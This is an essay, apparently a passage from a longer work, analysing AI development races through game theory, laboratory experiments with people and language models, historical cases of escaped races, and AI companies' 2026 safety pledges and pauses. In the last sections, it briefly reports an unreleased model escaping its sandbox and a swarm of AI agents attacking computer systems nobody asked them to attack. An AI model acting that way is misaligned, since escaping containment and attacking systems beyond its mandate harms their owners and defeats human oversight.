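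*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the best-known experiment with this game. Large groups quickly fell to the lowest effort, the worst equilibrium, while pairs usually reached the best one. In *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, Crawford (1991) attributes this pattern to players' uncertainty about one another, and notes that traditional theories of how players choose between equilibria don't explain it. Size can matter even in small groups. Di Girolamo (2015) found that groups of three coordinated more successfully than groups of six over ten rounds.

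This is mildly encouraging for a race between two or three developers, but less so if a dozen companies could each build a dangerous system.

In 2006 the economist Roberto Weber found that some large groups kept up a high level of effort if they started as pairs, which coordinate easily, and added members slowly, letting newcomers see how the group had played so far. Groups that started large did not. An agreement between AI developers could also start with two members and admit others once it had a good record. However, people who had not yet joined one of Weber's groups could not harm it, whereas a developer outside an AI agreement can keep racing. If one racer is enough to endanger everyone, the first two members gain little safety while they wait for the rest to join.

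### Is q* all that matters?

The required confidence depends only on the ratio of two losses, R − T and P − S. In the running assurance game, these are 9 and 16. If T rose to 55.5 and S to 27, both losses would halve, so their ratio and q* (64%) would not change, but a developer that guessed wrong about its rival would lose half as much. A player who cared only about making the better choice would behave the same way in both games.

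Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck (2001), in *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*, tested this by varying the penalty for a wrong guess while keeping q* fixed. Players coordinated more often when the penalty was larger. More coordination isn't necessarily better, since two players who both race have also coordinated.

A later experiment, *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games*, casts doubt on this explanation. It also considered how much the payoff from each choice varies with what the other player does. In the running example, restraint brings between 19 and 60 points, a range of 41, while racing brings between 35 and 51, a range of 16. When the experimenters kept the ratio between the two ranges constant, a larger penalty had no effect on people's choices, but changing the ratio while keeping the penalty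 constant changed their choices sharply. Under either explanation, two races with the same q* could turn out differently, so q* is a useful but incomplete guide to what people will do.

### An AI race in the laboratory

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han designed a game to resemble an AI race and reported the results in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026). They recruited 471 people online, 340 of whom finished. Participants played in pairs, each as a company racing for technological supremacy.

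In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development, which correspond to restraint and racing. Safe moved a company forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it averaged nine. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and companies that tied shared the prize.

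The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. Domingos and Han set the maximum at 10%, 60% or 90% for different pairs. The loser faced no such risk and kept what it had earned.

The payoffs in a single round were T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. This is a Deadlock, so both players do better if both are Unsafe than if both are Safe. The risk of a setback can reverse that over the whole race. Two companies that are always Safe can each expect 59 points, from half the prize and nine rounds at 1 point. Two that are always Unsafe can each expect 68 points multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback. The two totals are equal at a maximum risk of about 13%, and above that the players face a social dilemma.

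The table gives the expected totals for companies that make the same choice in every round, and how often people chose Unsafe. The required confidence follows from the totals.

| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game | Required confidence (q*) | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | none is enough | 64% |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | assurance game | 68% | 56% |
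| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | assurance game | 3% | 56% |

Given these totals, the race would be a prisoner's dilemma if the maximum risk were between about 13% and 51%, a range the experiment did not test.

People could also change their choice between rounds. A company that plays Unsafe once and then copies its rival will beat an always-Safe rival by half a step, at very little risk, so always playing Safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. Domingos and Han compared four plans and found that always playing Unsafe is the stable outcome at 10% and 60% risk. At 90%, the only stable plan is to start Safe and then copy the rival.

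That last result is partly due to the rule that only winners suffer setbacks. Against a rival that always plays Unsafe, a company that starts Safe and then copies the rival finishes half a step behind. It avoids the setback and keeps about 17 points, whereas playing Unsafe from the first round would give it an expected 7. Finishing second would not protect a company from a catastrophe that harmed both.

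However one analyses the payoffs, people should have been much safer at 90% than at 60%. Domingos and Han predicted in their preregistration that the higher risk would increase Safe choices, but the data did not support this. The 64% rate at a maximum risk of 10% is significantly higher than the other two, but they added that group later, and about 70% of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group. Once they controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between risk levels after the first round were no longer significant.

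Inexperience may be part of the reason. Each person played only one race, and beginners in repeated prisoner's dilemmas respond weakly to the payoffs too. Participants also had only two minutes to decide and £2 at stake, so they may not have calculated the totals in the table. The heads of AI companies have more time and better advice, but they don't know the probabilities, which the participants could see on their screens.

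### Reacting to the rival

The best predictor of a person's choice in this race was the rival's previous move. In the simpler of Domingos and Han's statistical models, if the rival chose Unsafe, the odds that the person would choose Unsafe in the next round more than doubled. People's willingness to take risks, which the experimenters had measured with a choice between gambles, made no detectable difference. Many participants thus seem to have matched their rival's previous choice, even though Unsafe paid more in every round. Matching the other player is the best reply in an assurance game.

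The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind leads to unsafe development, is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This association was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After a round in which only the player had chosen Unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with leaders more likely to choose Unsafe again. Domingos and Han did not plan these analyses in advance and caution against interpreting the results as causal.

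The effect of a company's position in the race is hard to study in this game because Unsafe choices put a company ahead. Reckless players will be overrepresented among the leaders, which could hide a real tendency for people to take more risks when they fall behind. An experiment that gave some players a head start at random would be a better test.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the same race, with the same model in charge of both companies. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

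The models also differed in how they responded to risk. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe between 12% and 15% of the time at every level of risk. Gemini-3-Flash chose it 100% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 54% of the time when it was 90%. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe at 10% and almost never at 90%, which is roughly the best strategy given the payoffs and very unlike what people did.

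A model can choose Unsafe about as often as people do and still play differently. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54% of the time, but its rival's previous move, the best predictor of what people did, was a poor predictor of the model's next move. Claude Sonnet 5 reacted to its rival much as people do, though it chose Unsafe far less often. Each model's play also varied much less than that of the human participants. When Pham and colleagues sorted the races by their sequence of moves, they found eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, while every race by Claude Opus 5 followed one of two, both starting with a round in which both companies chose Safe.

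Pham and colleagues also ran races between three, four or five copies of a model, and here too the effect of position was hard to isolate. When the prompt didn't describe the company's boss, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When the prompt described a boss who liked taking risks, the order reversed, to 63% when leading and 50% when last. They suspect this happened because the leading companies had got ahead by choosing Unsafe often.

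Describing the boss as the most risk-loving rather than the most cautious raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. No change in the payoffs had nearly as consistent an effect across the models.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave a comprehension test to another, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. They did not report this test for the seven models in the main comparison, which may well have done better. Without those results, a low rate of Unsafe choices could reflect either an understanding of the payoffs or a response to the word "Unsafe".

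### Stories written to fit a game

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models on 1,535 short stories about AI dangers, each written to fit one of six two-player games. They treated races for more capable AI as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. On average, the models chose what was best for the two players together in 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas and 57% of the stag hunts.

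A player who followed the payoffs would never cooperate in the first game and might well do so in the second, so a gap of only ten points is surprising. The averages conceal very different models:

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |

Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2 cooperated less often in the assurance game, where cooperation can be the best reply, than in the prisoner's dilemma. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated more often in the assurance game, as game theory would suggest.

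Much of the cooperation in the prisoner's dilemmas came from the stories. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story and left only the payoffs, the models chose the equilibrium, mutual defection, 91% of the time. Across all six games, telling six of the models that a trusted mediator would recommend a move raised the share of socially best choices by 31 points, while telling them about a binding contract raised it by only 3 points. This is odd, because a binding agreement to cooperate would remove a prisoner's dilemma altogether.

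A language model, GPT-5.1, assigned the games in this benchmark, so the benchmark isn't evidence that capability races really are prisoner's dilemmas. The model went through 1,612 entries in a database of AI risks, found 604 that involved strategic interaction, and matched each with every game that plausibly fit, about three on average. It then wrote a story for each match. Two people who read 30 of the stories usually agreed on which game each one described, which shows that the stories are clear but not that the games fit the actual risks.

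In one story, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons. As written, this is a prisoner's dilemma because the minister's best outcome is a decisive edge over a rival that accepts the limits. If he feared an accident more than he wanted that edge, the same decision could be an assurance game.

War games give players more control over the payoffs. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes simulated races in which people played companies and governments without a table of payoffs. The players could decide how much they wanted to win, but the designers of a war game still choose how dangerous the technology is and how much a lead is worth.

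## Historical escapes: were they assurance games?

The races that people have stopped might show which game real rivals face, because nobody chose the payoffs the way someone has to in an experiment or a war game.

The two games look alike while everyone is racing. To tell them apart, we have to see what a rival does when it has good reason to believe the other side will keep holding back. It takes advantage in a prisoner's dilemma but holds back too in an assurance game.

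Historical cases are rarely a clean version of this test. A rival may take advantage because it isn't confident enough in what it sees, or hold back only because it fears retaliation or a fine, as players do in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The most informative cases are therefore those in which people trusted the others to hold back and could have cheated without punishment.

### Hockey helmets and foot-binding

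Schelling's hockey players went without helmets because the other players did. *Newsweek* looked into their reasons in 1969, after Teddy Green, a Boston player, suffered a brain injury from a stick. Schelling reports that many players thought a helmet would make them less effective and put them at a disadvantage. For them T was greater than R, since a bareheaded player would have an edge over rivals in helmets. Others feared ridicule, which would disappear if everyone wore a helmet, so they may have been in an assurance game.

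A column in the Taipei Times (2005) reports that hockey players almost always favour a helmet rule when they vote in secret. This doesn't show which game they were in, because players in both games prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing and so would vote for the rule.

The National Hockey League made helmets compulsory in 1979 but exempted players who had already signed contracts. Most players already wore one. The exemption came close to the test described above, because a veteran could legally play without a helmet against rivals who wore them. Some did so for the rest of their careers, and the last of them, Craig MacTavish, retired in 1997. So players seem to have had different payoffs. The rule was easy to enforce for new players, and it also changed how wearing a helmet looked to others. Schelling points out that a player who chooses to wear a helmet may look cowardly, but nobody thinks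 a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires.

The end of foot-binding in China is a stronger candidate for an assurance game. *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie, 1996) describes how families bent the toes of girls aged about six to eight under the sole and bandaged the feet tightly to keep them about four inches long. Perhaps one girl in ten died. Families did this because they believed a daughter with natural feet could not make a proper marriage. The missionary Justus Doolittle reported in 1865 that some Chinese people thought the custom useless but felt obliged to follow it so their daughters could marry properly.

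China's Manchu rulers tried to abolish foot-binding in 1665 and again in 1847, and failed both times. In 1874 missionaries founded a society whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Larger societies followed in Shanghai in 1895 and 1897, and the second of these eventually had 300,000 members. The revolutionary government banned the custom in 1912, this time with success in many places. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, the proportion of bound feet was 99% in 1889, 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919. (The figures presumably describe girls of the age for binding, since many older women would still have had bound feet in 1919.)

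Mackie explains the change as a move from one equilibrium to another. No family could safely stop alone, but the two halves of the pledge together created a supply of husbands for daughters with natural feet. The societies also taught people about binding's harms, which reduced the number of families needed to make the change worthwhile.

He goes too far in saying that members had no temptation to break the pledge once the society was large enough to benefit them. On Schelling's account of critical mass, a group can be large enough to benefit its members and still too small to remove each member's incentive to leave. The early societies relied on the dishonour of breaking a public promise, a mild form of punishment that was no longer necessary once most families had stopped.

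The best evidence that this was an assurance game is that families never went back to binding once most girls had natural feet. Small feet had been a mark of status, so an ambitious family might then have bound its daughter's feet to win her a richer husband. If families had wanted that advantage, the custom should have crept back.

Perhaps the payoffs changed first. In a footnote, Mackie reports an objection from the anthropologist Hill Gates, who found that the women she surveyed almost never remembered hearing any campaign against foot-binding. She thought the custom declined because factory goods replaced the textiles that girls with bound feet had made at home. Natural feet might then have become the better choice whatever other families did, which would make the later game Harmony. Mackie replies that the two explanations are compatible, and that Gates's own evidence shows the custom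 ending quickly wherever it ended. But a sudden supply of cheap cloth could also have ended it quickly, so speed alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Treaties that changed the payoffs

Oil tankers used to fill their empty cargo tanks with seawater for stability, then pump the oily water into the sea. An international convention of 1954, amended in 1962 and 1969, limited these discharges. Nobody was likely to see a captain break the limit far from land, and obeying it took time and cost money. A tanker operator who was sure that everyone else obeyed still had a reason to cheat, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

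A later treaty, MARPOL, added rules about the ships themselves. Its oil regulations replaced the 1954 convention on 2 October 1983, according to the text published by Slov-Lex (2025), Slovakia's legal database. Large new tankers had to carry ballast water in separate tanks, away from the oil, and be able to wash their cargo tanks with crude oil instead of seawater. Older tankers needed only one of these two features.

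Mitchell (1994), in *Regime design matters*, found much higher compliance with the equipment rules than with the discharge limits, even though the industry had preferred discharge limits because they were cheaper. The comparison is unusually good because both rules applied to the same countries over the same period, and both gave the industry strong economic reasons to disobey. An inspector in any port could see whether a tanker had the right equipment, and shipyards and insurers could see it before the ship sailed.

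The equipment rules also made the ports' choices reinforce one another. Each additional port that turns away substandard tankers makes them less valuable, which gives other shipowners more reason to build to the standard. The economist Scott Barrett has used tanker standards to illustrate this effect. Teaching slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) summarise his wider finding that states struggle to enforce agreements to cooperate but can coordinate relatively easily.

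Part of the equipment rule was also cheap to obey. Barker and Allsop (1981), two employees of BP's shipping company, explain in *Crude Oil Washing* that large tankers adopted the method because it reduced the time spent washing tanks with water and prevented sludge from building up. A 1978 conference then accepted it as an alternative to separate ballast tanks. These benefits cannot explain compliance with the rule on ballast tanks, which take up space that could have carried cargo.

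Operators continued to cheat where inspectors could not see them. Long after the equipment rules came in, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, cited an estimate that illegal discharges from routine operations each year equalled more than eight times the *Exxon Valdez* spill. The treaty had moved part of the decision from the open sea to the shipyard, where cheating was harder, but it had not made polluters willing to hold back if others did.

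The Montreal Protocol dealt with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer. Every country benefits when others stop using them, so each may be tempted to leave the cost to the rest. Twenty-four countries negotiated the treaty in 1987, and every member of the United Nations later ratified it. *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* reports that developed countries phased out CFCs by 1995 and the rest of the world did so by 2010.

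The treaty threatened to restrict trade with countries that stayed outside it. *Earth stewardship* credits part of its success to this threat.

A trade restriction can change the prisoner's dilemma in the first table into an assurance game. Suppose restricted trade lowers each side's payoff by 10 points whenever one restrains and the other races. T falls from 66 to 56 and S from 34 to 24, while R and P remain at 60 and 50.

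| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 60, 60 | 24, 56 |
| A races | 56, 24 | 50, 50 |

This is an assurance game, but the required confidence q* is 26/30, or 87%, because the restriction also hurts a country that joins alone. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) similarly conclude, in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, that linking trade to a global public good produces at best a coordination game. Countries still need a reason to expect others to join, and the Montreal Protocol took effect only after enough countries had joined.

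Some countries may have been willing to cut CFCs without the threat of trade restrictions. American government estimates from the time implied that the United States would benefit from cutting its own CFCs even if nobody else did, because the expected savings from fewer skin cancers were so large. Its situation was closer to a Harmony game, in which each player does best by cooperating whatever the others do. For countries that expected smaller benefits or higher costs, the trade restrictions could determine whether they made the cuts.

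An older treaty took the same approach with fewer players. In 1911 the countries hunting fur seals in the North Pacific agreed to stop killing them at sea, where hunters had been competing for a shrinking herd. In his slides for *International Environmental Cooperation in the 21st Century*, Barrett sums up the treaty as having "changed the rules of the game" and says it also shared out the catch, enforced both participation and compliance, and deterred newcomers.

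### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Barrett (1998) argued that the main obstacle to international cooperation is the difficulty of deterring free riders, rather than of enforcing compliance. A country that does not want to obey a treaty can usually refuse to join it. The Soviet Union instead joined the biological weapons treaty and broke it in secret.

President Richard Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons, and the country then destroyed its stockpile. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons but created no inspectorate.

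The Soviet Union helped sponsor the convention while expanding its own programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, whose laboratories and factories developed weapons under the cover of civilian medical and industrial work. Anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. The West learned much more in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme.

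This case could fit either model. One side held back and the other took advantage, as the test predicts for a prisoner's dilemma. But the Soviet Union may not have believed that the United States was holding back. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues had dismissed Nixon's announcement as a cover for a more secret programme. If Soviet leaders thought the same, they could have been in an assurance game but trusted the United States too little to stop.

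Other evidence suggests that American restraint would not have ended the Soviet programme even if Soviet leaders had trusted it. Soviet biologists, among them Yuri Ovchinnikov, persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering could produce new kinds of weapon, and the military money also helped to revive a science that Stalin's government had crippled. Those were reasons to continue whatever the Americans did. Alibek also said that he and other Soviet inspectors found no offensive programme when they visited American sites in December 1991, but that his superiors still wanted a report saying there was one.

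That is weak evidence about the 1970s, because it comes from one man's recollection of events in the last weeks of the Soviet Union, when thousands of people already owed their jobs to the programme. Few public records show how the leadership itself compared the two options. We therefore know that the Soviet Union raced while its rival held back, but not whether it did so out of greed, out of fear or to serve the interests of the people who ran the programme.

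The American side is easier to classify. The United States gave up its biological weapons before there was a treaty and without any assurance about the Soviet Union. It had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, its military saw limited use for biological weapons, and it did not want to advertise a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy. Restraint was apparently its best choice whatever its rival did, so the outcome resembles Roussel and colleagues' Subversion world, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races.

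### Were the successes really stag hunts?

The five cases are weaker evidence than they first seem for the claim that many races end because the people in them were playing a stag hunt all along and only needed to discover it.

| Case | Obstacle | What changed | Did compliance need punishment? | Assurance game from the start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hockey helmets | ridicule and a feared disadvantage | the league's rule | yes, but enforcement was easy | for some players |
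| Foot-binding | marriage prospects | pledges, and perhaps the value of girls' work | dishonour, at first | probably |
| Oil tankers | cheating at sea | equipment that inspectors can see | yes | no |
| Montreal Protocol | free riding | the threat of trade restrictions | yes, mostly as a threat | not for countries that needed the threat |
| Biological Weapons Convention | secrecy and distrust | American renunciation, then a treaty | there was almost none, and the Soviet Union cheated | unclear |

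Only foot-binding is a good example of an assurance game from the beginning, and Gates offers another explanation even for that case. The tanker and CFC treaties worked by changing what people gained from racing.

It is also circular to call a race an assurance game because it ended in cooperation, and then to explain the cooperation by calling the race an assurance game. Avoiding this requires evidence from before the race ended about what the participants preferred. Some exists, but most of it bears on a different question. In a 1980 survey that Mackie cites, 70 female and 40 male Somali university students gave their views on female genital mutilation. Most of the women (60%) and men (58%) favored abolishing it, yet 66% of the women and half of the men planned to have it done to their daughters.

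Mackie calls this a sure sign of being trapped in an inferior convention, but people in a prisoner's dilemma would also vote to abolish a practice that they intended to continue. Doolittle's report on foot-binding and the hockey players' secret ballots leave the same gap. All three suggest that people preferred mutual restraint to mutual racing (R over P). To show that they were in an assurance game, somebody would have had to ask what they would do if nobody else followed the practice, which compares R with T.

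Even the right question might not get a reliable answer. After Green's injury, another Boston player, Don Awrey, told *Newsweek* that he would start wearing a helmet no matter what anybody said. Schelling adds that anyone who watched Boston's games on television knew Awrey didn't.

In 1996 Mackie proposed that pledges like those against foot-binding could help to end genital mutilation in Africa. He later reported that in 1998 he learned of villages in Senegal that had invented the same kind of pledge without knowing of his article. The pledge had succeeded in one village, Malicounda, and was spreading to others. Mackie made his proposal before he learned of these pledges, so it is harder to dismiss as an explanation fitted to a known result. But he heard about those villages because their pledges had worked, and later reviews found that efforts to end the practice had made slow progress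 overall.

The same bias affects any list of famous escapes, since people write more about races that ended than about races that didn't. Imagine 100 races, half of them assurance games and half prisoner's dilemmas. If 40% of the assurance games and 10% of the prisoner's dilemmas end in restraint, 20 of the 25 races that end in restraint will be assurance games. A historian who studied only those 25 might think the next race has an 80% chance of being an assurance game, when the true figure is 50%. The historian would also miss the 30 assurance games in which everyone kept racing.

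### What the successes had in common

Of the features that the successes shared, visible compliance has the best evidence, because Mitchell could compare a visible rule with a hidden one among the same countries. Anyone could see a helmet, a natural foot or a separate ballast tank, but oil going into the sea at night or a weapons laboratory inside a medical institute was likely to go unseen. Schelling makes a related point about people who prefer to carry a weapon only when others do. If everyone's weapons are hidden, they cannot tell which choice is better for them. He thought reliable checks could help even if banning the weapons was impossible.

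Cheating also brought fairly small gains in the races that ended. Washing tanks with crude oil saved time, and manufacturers soon had substitutes for many uses of CFCs. A family that bound its daughter's feet after everyone else had stopped might have gained little, since the men around her no longer expected it. Soviet scientists, by contrast, promised weapons that no other country had. The evidence for this pattern is weaker because it comes mainly from the races that ended, and people may infer that cheating brought small gains from the fact that so few cheated.

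Most of the successes also depended on enough people taking part. A pledge society needed enough sons to marry its daughters, and trade restrictions hurt outsiders more as the treaty gained members. Schelling shows that the size of the group can then determine which game it is in. In the earlier example of eleven developers, restraint became each one's best choice once seven others restrained. Suppose there were only seven developers in total, with the same payoffs as before for any given number who restrained. If all seven restrained, each would get 43.6 points, but any of them could get 44.6 by racing, so they would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Group size matters in this way when benefits grow with the number of participants, as with a choice of marriage partners or a network of ports. It does not when the danger disappears once nobody is racing, because even two developers could remove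 that danger if both held back.

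## Evidence from AI companies

The people in those historical races left little record of what they would have done if everyone else had held back. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has stated in writing part of what it would do in that situation. In 2026 it and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also held back some of their work while other developers carried on. Most of what the two companies say fits an assurance game. Their behaviour is harder to interpret, because a company can pause for reasons unrelated to its rivals.

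### What Anthropic promises if others are careful

In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment, under which the company would temporarily stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. A developer that kept such a promise whatever its rivals did would be acting as if the game were Harmony.

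Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company blames a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This compares P with S, as the British railway memorandum did. But Anthropic also considers what it would do if its rivals were careful, and an appendix sets out three promises:

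- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their precautions. It will delay development and deployment until it can.
- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make that case itself, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
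- If a competitor adopts a better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do as well, but won't necessarily delay.

Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors implies that R is greater than T. It makes no such promise for when its rivals are close behind and careless, which fits P being greater than S. Together, these two rankings give the payoff order of an assurance game. The promise about a clear lead is similar to the behavior of the leader in Roussel and colleagues' model, who pauses whatever the laggard does.

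Anthropic seems to require high confidence, since it wants strong evidence about every competitor. With several independent rivals, it has to be surer of each one than it would if it had only one rival. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions are met.

The promises about careful rivals and a clear lead also apply only to highly capable models. As of July 2026, Anthropic defined these as models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that had dramatically accelerated AI progress, roughly doubling its rate. Neither promise requires anything until Anthropic decides that a model has reached this level. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the old policy gave the company a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive measures or a pause. The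 new promises keep some of that incentive.

Rivals might also doubt the promises because Anthropic changed its earlier one. An Anthropic employee who had pushed for the change writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy always allowed for revision if other developers did not make similar commitments. The employee also concedes that Anthropic had let people think it was binding itself. One reader replied on LessWrong that Anthropic employees had told them it was more than a dozen times. Since April, the company has added that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, which leaves it free to pause alone but does not oblige it to.

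### What the companies would do together

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for a general slowdown (Amodei, 2026). He was concerned that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek an international agreement. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else.

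Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that the industry should pace the frontier and said his company would admit evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the American government in an open letter to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing.

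OpenAI's decision to match Anthropic fits an assurance game, but a company playing tit-for-tat in a repeated prisoner's dilemma would have done the same. Admitting evaluators is also a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down. In December, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company had fully delivered, because both had let evaluators in but stopped short of employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. Rivals would have to rely on these evaluators to learn whether a company was keeping its word, so restricting evaluators' access limits how confident rivals can be.

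The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is similarly weak because it is voluntary and carries no legal penalty. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it at the end of September 2026. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, and Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord advocated steps like his evaluators for the whole industry. A signatory that broke it would risk some embarrassment but otherwise get the same temptation payoff, T, as before. The accord could still change behaviour in an assurance game, provided that rivals learn what the auditors find.

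Amodei's proposals of 30 November give a rough measure of how much Anthropic will do alone. The company will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days absurdly short, and assumes for the sake of argument that AI will reach a critical level after six more generations of models. On that assumption, Anthropic's voluntary waits would total 12 weeks, and the legally required ones 12 to 18 months. American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Amodei's essay, as summarised in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*. If its rivals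 didn't wait, a company might therefore lose its lead by waiting 12 weeks, and would fall well behind by waiting a year or more.

Anthropic apparently prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing and fears holding back alone. That doesn't show whether it would rather race while others hold back (T) than hold back with them (R), just as the hockey players' votes for a helmet rule didn't show which they preferred. A better clue is Amodei's call, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, for companies to set standards together voluntarily while legislation is pending. He expects this to go better with evaluators who can verify compliance. That would be verification without penalties, which is a remedy for an assurance game.

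OpenAI published its own proposal within hours of Amodei's. The company wants common standards so that developers can keep building more capable models without putting those that take more precautions at a competitive disadvantage, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The proposal leaves open how to enforce them. Its preferred measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still pull ahead of its rivals, so its scores would give them little assurance.

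All of this concerns a slower pace. Amodei rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that companies can build it safely. Only his worry about authoritarian states depends on what rivals do. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it, and suspects that he wouldn't. If Mowshowitz is right, Amodei faces a Deadlock over a halt and an assurance game over a slowdown, with the same rivals at the same time.

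### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI first slowed down in August, when it paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. An unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). By 11 September the company had launched GPT-6 Astra, and Altman was discussing a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Later that month OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. At the start of December it was still unclear whether that pause had ended (Webtekno, *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*).

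Anthropic delayed the first stage of its next model's training from November until at least January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. Earlier in the year, it had withheld its Mythos model from February to June.

Other developers did not visibly stop in response. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models on 9 November, when OpenAI may still have been paused. But companies train a model well before they release it, so these dates don't show whether any company changed the pace of its training.

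They also do not show which game the companies are playing, because that test needs a rival with good reason to believe that the other side will keep holding back. OpenAI says it paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic disclosed its delay in a share prospectus on 26 October, and no outsider had seen the original schedule, as the sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* by Tech Trenches points out. Google could not have checked that Anthropic had stopped, and could expect it to resume within weeks. Carrying on under those conditions makes sense in both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma.

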